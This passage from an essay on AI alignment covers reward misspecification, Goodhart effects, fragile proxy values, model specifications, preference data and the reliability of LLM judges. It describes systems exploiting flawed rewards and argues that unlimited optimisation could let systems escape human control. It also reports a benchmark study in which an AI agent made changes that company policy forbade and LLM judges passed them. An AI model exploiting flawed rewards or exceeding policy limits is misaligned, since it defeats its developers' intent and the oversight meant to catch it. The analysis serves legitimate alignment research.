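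This can happen even if the measure is nearly always right. Suppose an article has 1,000 possible summaries. The reward function scores 999 of them correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The last summary is worthless, but the reward function wrongly gives it a score of 20. A system looks at some of the summaries at random and picks the one with the highest score.

| Summaries considered | Chance of including the flawed one | Average quality of the choice |
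|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.9 |
| 500 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

Looking at more summaries helps at first, because the system finds better ones. Beyond a certain point, the system is increasingly likely to find the flawed summary, and it picks that summary whenever it finds it. The reward function is equally accurate in every row. A developer who checked it on 100 random summaries would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors.

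It is therefore better to look for errors among the outputs that the reward function favours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a system on a written reward function, ask for comparisons of its behaviour with a more ordinary system's, and use them to correct the reward function. In simulated tasks, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. But the comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, and people may recognise subtle failures less reliably.

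### Fragile values

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate a proxy must be before it is safe to optimise without limit. In their model, researchers train an AI system until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. Cross and colleagues call the system's values *catastrophic* if increasingly powerful optimisation is certain to reduce human value to its lowest possible level, whichever optimisation method the system uses.

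Their first model has a finite number of states of the world, each with a value between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states to which the system gives the wrong value. If people regard no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, then catastrophic values can pass the test whenever it allows even one error. The proof raises the value of the worst state to 1. In their example, a system controls two railway switches that can be set in four ways. The system gives the correct values to the three safe settings, which are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but gives a value of 1 to the setting that makes the trains crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an error in just one of them could still lead the system to choose a crash.

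The result is less severe if people regard some states as perfect. No state can have a value above 1, so a catastrophic system must be wrong about every perfect state as well as at least one bad one. If 10 states in 1,000 are perfect and people distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic system must have at least 11 errors. But a system with fewer errors may still do great harm with some methods of optimisation.

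In the second model, the world varies continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. A system passes the test if its values differ from human values by more than a chosen tolerance in no more than a chosen fraction of cases. However strict these two limits are, some catastrophic values will pass. The proof constructs such values by taking human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst possible state, so that the system rates that state as the best. The spike can always be made thin enough for the test to miss it.

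The third model gives the system much more information. Human value depends on several attributes, such as the number of meals a restaurant serves and how satisfied its customers are. The system's objective increases with every attribute that people want more of, but may trade the attributes off differently. Cross and colleagues prove that such a system can be certain to reduce human value to a given level or below if and only if human value is that low somewhere on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of points where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. The restaurant's frontier includes serving as many meals as possible with nobody enjoying them, so a system whose objective includes both attributes could still end up there. Such an outcome is less often the worst possible, because that requires a state that is neither better nor worse than any other in all respects at once.

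These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike in their proof as "not particularly natural". To estimate how likely such a proxy is, they would need to know which functions training tends to produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe them. The models also assume unlimited optimisation. A real system might never find a rare state that it rates highly, or might be unable to bring it about, though a system that is very good at searching is more likely to find one.

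The theorems show that a low average error cannot by itself prove a proxy safe to optimise. This is compatible with the STARC guarantee because the constant U in that guarantee can be very large. Suppose the intended values of a million summaries are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a written reward matches them except that it rates the worst summary slightly above the best. The distance between the two rewards is only about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a system that maximises the written reward will choose the worst summary, which is the largest possible loss. For the bound to hold here, U must be at least 577. Developers therefore need to know U before they can rely on a small distance.

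Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard systems optimise. One way to do this is with a *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It chooses at random from the options it rates most highly instead of always taking the top one. In the earlier example with 1,000 summaries, choosing at random from the top 100 would give the flawed summary only 1 per cent of the time. The average quality would be about 9.4, compared with zero for always choosing the top score. But this works only because most of the top 100 are good. If the reward function ranked 100 worthless summaries highest, the quantilizer would always choose one of them.

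### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also argue for a limit. They first argue that even if developers could write down exactly what they wanted, training wouldn't produce a system that fully achieved it. The model may be too small to represent the best policy, the developers can train it on only a sample of the cases it will meet, and training stops before it has found the best version. In practice, all three leave the system short of its objective. Since the objective is only a proxy for the developers' intentions, these errors in training add to errors in specification.

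Maier and colleagues then rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi about what happens as optimisation becomes stronger. We can think of a proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error. A summary could score 20 because its quality is 20 and the error is zero, or because its quality is zero and the error is 20. Which explanation is more likely depends on whether extreme quality or extreme error is more common. If extreme quality is more common, choosing higher scores continues to help. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, the benefit may fade to nothing. If they are much more common, further optimisation can reduce quality, in some cases without limit. The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, but Maier and colleagues treat them as a guide to a more general pattern.

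Nobody can measure how common extreme errors are without knowing the true goal, so developers can't tell in advance which case they are in. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences omits many things and can go wrong on any of them. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, since otherwise systems will eventually escape human control. This conclusion also assumes that capable systems will tend to preserve themselves and gain resources, whatever their goals.

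Their argument is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the harmful case is the usual one. The number of ways a proxy can fail does not determine how common extreme failures are. If a summary's quality can only lie between 0 and 10, it also can't decrease without limit, although it can still fall to zero. The proposed remedy, limiting optimisation, is uncertain too, because if nobody can find the point where optimisation becomes harmful, nobody can be sure that a particular limit stops short of it. Developers could still set a limit and lower it when they saw signs of trouble, but this might not prevent harm.

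### Written specifications

Developers of language models also describe the behavior they want in ordinary language, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Such documents can guide training as well as inform the public. Judges, often language models themselves, compare a model's replies with the text, and their verdicts become part of the reward.

A reply can follow a specification's text and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a specification for medical summaries requires them to mention every side effect that an article reports. If the article lists 60, a half-page summary that names them all will follow the rule but leave no room for anything else. A summary that runs one line over the permitted length to mention a fatal drug interaction breaks a rule but does what the rule's writers would have wanted. As with Alice's reward function, the rules are most reliable as evidence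 of what their writers wanted in the cases those writers had in mind.

Whether the target is a rule's text or its purpose depends on the question. If a company promises customers that a model will follow a published rule, the text defines the promise, and the authors' private wishes are irrelevant. If the company uses the rules to train a model to serve doctors well, the text is only a proxy for that goal.

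Rules can also conflict or leave cases undecided. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms then determine which principle takes priority, so they have considerable discretion over what a model learns. A model can therefore have goals that nobody wrote into its specification, even if every annotator followed it as well as possible.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, took 150,000 random pairs, and asked language models to write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. They gave the requests to twelve models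 and scored each reply from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. More than 70,000 scenarios in a set of 300,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

They then tested five OpenAI models against the company's 2025 Model Spec. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply complied. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type and counts replies that the judges found ambiguous as failures.

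| Scenarios | All five replies passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues regard cases where all five models fail as signs of a problem in the specification. If five quite different replies all break the rules, perhaps no reply can satisfy them. The researchers read such cases and found principles that contradicted each other. But five failures don't prove that a sixth reply would also fail, and models from one company may share a weakness. To prove a contradiction, someone has to show from the text that one rule requires what another forbids. In about 95 per cent of the scenarios with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, the judges passed at least one reply, so they thought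 the rules could be satisfied there.

They also found scenarios where very different replies all passed, and concluded that the specification gives too little guidance about which is best. This is a fault only if the specification's writers preferred some of those replies to others. They may have wanted to leave the choice to the model, as an editor may accept several good summaries of the same article.

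The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70 per cent of the time. Together, the three scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority verdict, and 49.4 per cent of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models being tested.

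Disagreement between judges helps identify wording that people should clarify, but judges who agree may still have misunderstood what the rule's authors meant. These results also don't carry over to later versions of the Model Spec or to Anthropic's constitution. A revision can remove one conflict and introduce another, so the tests have to be repeated on the current text.

Developers would need evidence from outside a specification to test whether it captures its purpose. They could ask its authors to decide difficult cases separately, without consulting the document, and ask other people to decide the same cases using only the document. If the authors agreed with each other but the readers reached different verdicts, the document would have failed to express what the authors wanted. If the authors disagreed, several purposes would be admissible, and no rewording could satisfy them all.

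## Preference data as an approximation of what people value

When developers fit a reward model to doctors' choices between summaries, the choices stand in for what the doctors value, and the reward model stands in for the doctors. Each step from what a doctor values to the score a summary gets can introduce a different error.

| Step | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From what a doctor values to the question | The wrong question | She wants to treat patients well, but the developers ask which summary is clearer |
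| From the question to her judgement | A mistaken judgement | She overlooks a wrong dose |
| From her judgement to the record | Lost information | She thinks both summaries are dangerous, but the record shows only that she chose the first |
| From many people's records to one data set | Misleading pooling | Surgeons and family doctors want different things, but the data treat them as one person |
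| From the data set to the reward model | A poor fit | The model learns to reward long words, which happened to be common in the chosen summaries |

Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the same kind can reveal only the last of these errors.

### What the Bradley–Terry formula leaves open

Developers commonly fit reward models with the *Bradley–Terry* formula. It gives each summary a reward, r, and assumes that people choose summary A over summary B with probability

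P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

We can turn this round to find the rewards from the choices:

r_A − r_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If doctors choose summary A 80 per cent of the time, the difference in reward between the two summaries is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. If they choose each summary half the time, the difference is zero.

The choices fix only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit them as well as rewards of 101.39 and 100. The developers could add a different amount for every article without changing any prediction. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy either, under a common form of training that also penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour.

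The missing amount does matter to a developer who wants to send doctors only the summaries that are good enough. A summary that scores 3 for one article may be worse than a summary that scores 1 for another, and both may be useless, so comparisons between summaries don't give her a cut-off. She could get one by adding "no summary" as an option and finding out which summaries the doctors prefer to it.

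The size of the difference also measures how reliably people choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Suppose 99 per cent of doctors reject a summary with a misspelt title, but only 60 per cent notice and reject one with a wrong dose. The formula gives a difference of 4.60 for the title and 0.41 for the dose, so the reward model gives the spelling mistake 11 times the weight.

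People can partly test the formula without knowing what anyone values. If doctors choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the two differences in reward add up to 2.77, and the formula predicts that doctors will choose A over C 94 per cent of the time. If they do so 85 per cent of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results. A perfect fit, however, shows only that some set of rewards predicts the choices.

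### Accuracy on comparisons the model has not seen

To test a reward model, developers usually hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model gives the higher reward to the summary the annotator chose. This shows whether what the model learned applies beyond its training examples, but not whether the annotators were right.

Suppose a short summary is better than a long one by 1, on the scale of the formula, but annotators add 2 to the long one for its length. The long summary then seems better to them by 1, so they choose it 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or 73 per cent, of the time. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly also scores the long summary higher by 1, so it ranks the pair wrongly. It is 73 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons of this pair, which is the most any model can achieve. A model that ranked the pair correctly would be only 27 per cent accurate,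 and the developers would reject it.

The annotators share this error, so collecting more comparisons would not help. Taking the majority vote of five annotators on each pair would make the data worse, because the majority would choose the long summary 88 per cent of the time.

An accuracy of 73 per cent may also look disappointing even when the reward model fits the data well. Two of these annotators would agree about this pair only 61 per cent of the time. Developers therefore need to know how consistent the annotators are to tell whether a low figure comes from a poor model or noisy data. A high figure can also mislead them, because it measures accuracy only on summaries like those in the test, while training pushes the system towards summaries the reward model overrates, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

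A developer who suspects a bias towards length could pad a summary with words that add no information and ask annotators to compare it with the original. If they choose the padded version 88 per cent of the time, their bias adds about 2 to its reward. She could subtract this from the longer summary's reward, and the short summary would correctly come out ahead by 1.

But she has assumed that the extra words are worth nothing. Perhaps doctors find a dense summary tiring and are better served by a looser one. The 2 points would then be part of what they value, and the long summary would be better. The doctors would make the same choices whether or not her assumption is right.

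### The same choices from opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how far this ambiguity extends in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

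Suppose a doctor always picks the shorter of two summaries. At least three descriptions fit.

| Planner | Reward for short | Reward for long | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Short |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Short |
| Indifferent: picks the short one whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Short |

A doctor who likes short summaries and one who dislikes them but always acts against her own wishes would both choose short summaries. Any behaviour can be explained in these two ways, because reversing every reward and also reversing how the planner responds to rewards leaves every choice unchanged. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

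Watching the doctor for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including what she would say if asked. An AI system trying to serve her would still have no safe course of action, because whatever it did, some reward function would fit everything it had observed and give it at least half the largest possible regret.

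Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the facts, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Reversing both a planner and a reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so the true description of a person and its opposite are almost equally simple. The description of the indifferent doctor may be simpler than either, since it only has to list what she does.

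In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic description has to contain more than an absurd one because its planner must include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd descriptions. Which description is favoured also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic description was the shortest.

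Later evidence can't show which description is right, either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by one of the paper's authors, compares the descriptions to two physical theories that make the same predictions, so no observation will ever change their relative probability. Physicists can ignore this because either theory will do for prediction, but the difference matters to an assistant, which should give the first doctor short summaries and the second doctor long ones.

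Nobody seriously believes that doctors choose the summaries they hate, but the result shows that our reason for rejecting this idea must come from something other than the record of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. But they don't always agree. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

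### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

The Bradley–Terry formula makes the normative assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-rational doctor and the indifferent one, and leaves open only the scale and the amount added for each article. But the formula treats every mistake as random, so a mistake that people regularly make in the same direction looks like something they want, as with the 2 points for length.

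A researcher can allow for particular biases instead. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Experiments like the one with padded summaries can measure a bias that someone has thought of, but any other bias will still end up in the rewards.

Researchers can also study people's errors where their aim is known, and assume that they make the same errors elsewhere. Economists have a similar problem, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because choices alone don't determine what a person wants, what she believes and how much weight she gives to the future. Her beliefs are easier to work out if the reward is known, as when a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. Similarly, developers could plant wrong doses in some summaries and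 count how many the annotators miss. To use that figure elsewhere, they would have to assume that annotators miss real errors about as often as planted ones.

Developers would also have to assume that annotators don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning people's errors treat their behaviour as fixed. But an annotator may miss half the wrong doses in her first week and very few in her tenth, so developers would have to repeat the test throughout the work.

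In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour an assumption called *resource rationality*, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. They think it may avoid the ambiguity that simplicity can't resolve. It also predicts that if annotators prefer long summaries because they have no time to read them properly, the preference will weaken when they have more time. Suppose the bonus for length falls from 2 to 0.5. The short summary is then ahead by 0.5, and annotators choose the long one only 38 per cent of the time. Most people would take this as evidence that the original preference was a mistake. Someone could still insist that the hurried choice was the sincere one, and no experiment could prove them wrong, but they would have to explain why annotators know less about what they want after thinking for longer.

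Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that is very likely to win, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She may stay in because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These two aims are opposites in this hand. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But this works only if we can tell which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody can read that directly from a human brain.

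### What counts as an annotator's mistake

All these checks treat some choices as mistakes, but whether a choice is a mistake depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotator has. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement, give evidence, or have the authority to decide. Coyne also divides the second role in two, because annotators may give evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks.

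Suppose 100 annotators compare two summaries, and 60 choose A.

| Role | What the result means | What would be an error | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Either 60 or 40 annotators have misjudged what the designers want | Choosing the summary that the designers would reject | The designers' own choices |
| Evidence about a fact | Either 60 or 40 annotators have the fact wrong | Choosing the summary that is in fact worse | An independent investigation of the fact |
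| Evidence about a community's views | About 60 per cent of the community may prefer A | Using annotators who don't resemble the community | A larger representative survey |
| Authority to decide | A wins, if the rule is a simple majority | Breaking the rules for choosing the panel or counting its votes | An audit of the procedure |

The first role is the easiest to assess because the designers are available and can judge a sample of the pairs themselves, though this measures only how well the annotators match the designers. When preferences are used as evidence about a fact, agreement between annotators gives some support, unless they share an error. For the last two roles, Coyne argues that developers shouldn't use agreement as a test of quality, since disagreement among the annotators may reflect disagreement among the public.

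A panel's decision creates the standard only if the panel has authority. Coyne thinks the panel must represent the population, its decisions must be reasonable interpretations of the question, and the developers must agree to accept them. Even then, the panel decides only about the summaries it sees, so a reward model that scores a million others is approximating what the panel would have decided about them.

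The Bradley–Terry formula ignores these differences. It turns a 60–40 split into a reward difference of 0.41, whether 60 doctors firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are nearly undecided. If each doctor judges the pair only once, the data are identical in both cases.

Developers can also undermine their own data by mixing the roles. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, an early language model trained with human feedback, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Coyne regards this screening as consistent with extending the designers' judgement. In a study of public opinion, the same screening would have been a serious fault because it removes the people whose views differ most from the designers'.

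The same project told annotators to keep outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of harm to use. Some might follow company policy, some their own conscience, and some what they take to be public opinion. The reward model would then learn a mixture of the three. Coyne also warns that a company may claim that experts or the public decided how its model behaves, even though its own staff selected and corrected the annotators.

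Coyne recommends collecting separate data for each quality. Annotators could give evidence about whether a drug dose is correct, extend the designers' judgement about tone, and have authority over whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. The developers would still have to decide how much each score counts, and he accepts that this raises the question of roles again.

### Do preferences represent values?

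Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that even a perfect record of preferences would leave out much of what people value. One reason is that people sometimes have no preference between two options. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. She may find neither better and yet not regard them as equally good, because freedom and prosperity are too different to weigh against each other. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

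The difference affects people's choices. Suppose summary A is best on side effects, summary B is best on dosage, and doctors split evenly between them. We then correct a misprint in A, and 99 per cent of the doctors prefer the corrected version to the original. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A and B the same reward, so it predicts that 99 per cent will also prefer the corrected A to B. But correcting a misprint is unlikely to decide the matter for a doctor who can't weigh side effects against dosage, so the doctors may still split almost evenly.

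Their second objection is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. A doctor may choose a summary because it admits that a trial was small or because it is short. The recorded choice is consistent with either reason, but the two would lead to different choices when an honest summary has to be long. Preferences also change. A person may learn that she was wrong, but she may also adapt to bad circumstances or develop new tastes, and then it is unclear which preferences an AI system should follow.

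Pooling preferences from many people causes a further problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training on them amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win in total. Suppose three doctors rank three summaries A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If every doctor compares every pair, A wins six comparisons, B wins seven and C wins two, so B gets the highest reward. But three of the five doctors rank A first, and A would have won if the developers had left out C, which no doctor ranks first.

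Defenders of preferences have several replies, some of which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to trade considerations off against each other, so a single scale does little harm. Writing half-page summaries for one group of doctors may be such a task. When preferences change because people learn, developers can use the preferences people would have if they were better informed, though this doesn't help when tastes change without anyone having been wrong. Developers would also struggle to do without some simple summary of what people want, because a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and still give little guidance in a new situation.

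Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit a system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They think much preference data already serves this purpose, because annotators usually say which output is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. On that view, the comparisons are still worth collecting as evidence about a standard. Negotiating a standard also means asking people what they prefer, as a defender of preferences could point out, though about rules instead of summaries. But people can give reasons for a rule and find out whether others accept them, which an annotator who clicks on one of two summaries can't do.

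### How researchers describe their preference data

To tell which of these problems a data set has, a reader needs to know who the annotators were and what the developers asked them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how often research papers report this. They started with four influential papers, found 576 published between 2016 and 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that were centrally about aligning AI with values. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

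They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for values. Ninety-one per cent did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. The choice of papers explains part of this, because all four starting papers are about training models with human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are more likely than others to treat values as preferences.

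Smart and colleagues give contradictory figures for how many papers report their number of annotators. They say that 29 of the 94 papers gave a number, usually below 100, but also that 77 per cent of the papers that used human raters did not. If the 29 papers were the other 23 per cent, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. Either figure would mean that many papers omit the number, but the review doesn't establish how many.

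The reviewers often disagreed on this question. They gave the same answer 64 per cent of the time, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.056, barely better than chance. On whether a paper defined values, they agreed 75 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. They report overall agreement of about 85 per cent, but their figures for the separate questions average about 70 per cent. The main finding, that most of these papers say little about what values are, probably holds, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

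### When experts disagree

Better documentation would not remove disagreement among careful and well-qualified people. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Twelve of the experts worked in language processing, 11 in computer science and four in materials chemistry, and all had at least five years' experience. They scored the ideas on up to six qualities, including technical validity and market size, using written descriptions of what each score meant.

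Hirota and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Among the language-processing experts, alpha ranged from −0.23 on whether customers needed the product to 0.48 on market size. Among the chemists, it ranged from −0.28 on technical validity to 0.46 on innovativeness. Agreement was therefore low even on whether a product could work, which is close to a question of fact rather than a matter of taste.

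They also took the ideas that each expert scored above his or her own median and measured the share of ideas on either of two experts' lists that were on both. They found more agreement this way, and take it as evidence that the experts share some idea of quality and differ mainly in how they use the scale. But two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third on this measure and about zero on alpha, so the higher number is weak evidence of real agreement.

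Their other experiment asked whether each expert at least had a personal standard. They gave language models up to nine earlier scores and asked them to predict how a particular expert would score a new idea. For most qualities, the predictions were closer when the earlier scores came from the same expert than from others, which suggests that some of the disagreement is stable.

This doesn't show that the experts value different things. Some gave much higher scores than others on average, and a model can predict a strict expert better just by learning that he is strict. When annotators compare two summaries, strictness has no effect, because it would lower both scores equally. Preference data may therefore contain less disagreement than these scores, or disagreement of another kind.

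Developers could find out how much of the doctors' disagreement is noise by giving them some of the same pairs of summaries again a month later. If the doctors often reversed their own choices, much of the disagreement would be noise, and averaging would help. If each doctor repeated her choices but the doctors still differed from one another, averaging would produce a standard that perhaps none of them holds. The developers would then have to ask the doctors for their reasons. Doctors who had missed a wrong dose could correct their choices, while those who wanted different things from a summary might need different summaries.

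## Testing an assessment method where the right answer is known

When developers can't tell whether a judge is assessing new summaries correctly, they can still test it on summaries whose correct assessments they already know. They hide the answers from the judge and count its mistakes. They then rely on it for cases where nobody knows the answer.

Suppose an editor has checked several hundred summaries line by line and knows which ones contain a serious error. An LLM judge reads the same summaries without her notes, and passes 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the faulty ones. The developers then give it 10,000 new summaries, and it passes 69 per cent of them. If p is the share of the new summaries that are sound, then

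0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.69

so p is 0.7, although nobody has checked a single new summary.

This calculation still works if the new summaries differ from the old ones in many ways, including how many are sound. But the judge's two error rates must stay the same, so the new summaries have to resemble the old ones in whatever causes its errors. If the new faults are subtler and the judge passes half of the faulty summaries, the same 69 per cent pass rate means that only 47.5 per cent of the summaries are sound. We can't tell from the judge's verdicts alone which figure is right.

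Known cases also become less useful if developers keep adjusting a judge until it does well on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of calibrating a judge against reference labels for 54 code repositories. Exact agreement rose from 46.3 to 51.85 per cent, a gain of three repositories. Rewriting the criteria in rounds two to five did not improve agreement, and the only gain came from making the judge give its reasons before its score. A gain of three could easily be luck, and a fair estimate of the judge's accuracy would need cases not used in the adjustments.

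### Taking away the answer key

A language model may judge answers well when given the correct answer but badly without it. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the difference on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental cells. Six AI systems answered every question, all using the language model Qwen3-14B but looking up information in different ways. Of their 4,530 answers, 20.4 per cent were correct.

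Three language models then judged the answers. They saw either the answer key, the material the system had retrieved, or only the question and the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge called correct.

| Judge | With the key | With the retrieved material | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.2 | 36.0 | 48.4 |
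| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 31.7 | 62.1 |

When Opus had the retrieved material instead of the key, it accepted about the right number of answers only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled. It rejected 33.2 per cent of the correct answers and accepted 8.9 per cent of the wrong ones. In every 1,000 answers, 204 were correct and 796 were wrong, so Opus rejected about 68 correct answers and accepted about 71 wrong ones. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.982 with the key, 0.576 with the retrieved material and 0.557 with neither. The retrieved material helped so little because it contained at most eight passages, which can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers.

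These figures also let us try out the correction from the start of this section. With only the question and the answer, Opus accepted 11.1 per cent of all the wrong answers and rejected 30.7 per cent of the correct ones. Applying those rates to its reported 23.0 per cent gives 20.4 per cent, as it should, because the rates come from the same answers. But one of the six systems could query the database directly, and Opus called 66.4 per cent of its answers correct. The correction then gives

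(0.664 − 0.111) ÷ (1 − 0.307 − 0.111) = 0.95

The true figure was 52.6 per cent, so the correction made the estimate much worse. Opus had accepted 46.6 per cent of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6 to 11 per cent for the systems that retrieved text. The error rates didn't carry over from one kind of answer to another, even though the judge and the questions were the same.

Without the key, the two Qwen judges couldn't even rank the systems correctly. Both gave first place to the system that looked nothing up, which was right only 4.2 per cent of the time. Qwen3-14B had written that system's answers from memory, so as a judge it may have found its own mistakes plausible. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B accepted even more of those mistakes.

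Han and colleagues found that six of the 755 answers in the answer key rested on records that probably mixed measurements under indoor light with standard ones. Removing those six questions hardly changed the results.

A judge that has the answer key only has to compare it with the answer being judged. Developers who test the judge this way therefore learn little about how well it will do when it has to work out the answer itself. To measure that, they need to withhold all the information the judge won't have in use.

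### More agreement without the key

Judges may agree with each other more often when they can't see the correct answer. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge plans for using software tools, such as which tools to call and in what order. A program also scored each plan against a verified answer. Pairs of judges gave the same score 79.1 per cent of the time when they could see that answer and 92.6 per cent of the time when they couldn't.

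Verma and colleagues attribute the increase to "prompt-driven verdict compression". When judging without the key, the judges had instructions to give full marks by default, so their scores bunched together. A developer with no program to check the scores against might have concluded that removing the key had improved the judges.

The key didn't help every judge. It lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with the program's scores by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues think these models relied too heavily on the key and penalised plans that would have worked but ordered the steps differently. To test this, they gave the judges a key from another task. On medium and hard tasks, Gemini agreed with the program equally often with the wrong key and the right one.

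I think this is evidence against their claim, though they regard it as confirmation. A judge that followed the wrong key closely should have marked good plans as bad and done much worse than with the right key. The result fits better with the idea that seeing a key changed how Gemini marked, whatever the key contained.

### Comparing judges with people

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im 2026) gets its known answers partly from people. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an AI agent to change bookings or orders. The benchmark scores a conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one. A company with real customers has no correct database, so it may use an LLM to judge the conversation instead.

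Across 2,160 conversations, the judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2 per cent of the time but matched the benchmark's verdict only 56.2 per cent of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing these verdicts. Im estimates from their labels that the judge wrongly passed the agent in 39.9 per cent of all conversations and wrongly failed it in only 1.8 per cent.

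In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the company's policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed at least ten of them, even when given the policy. A stronger model passed six without the policy. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

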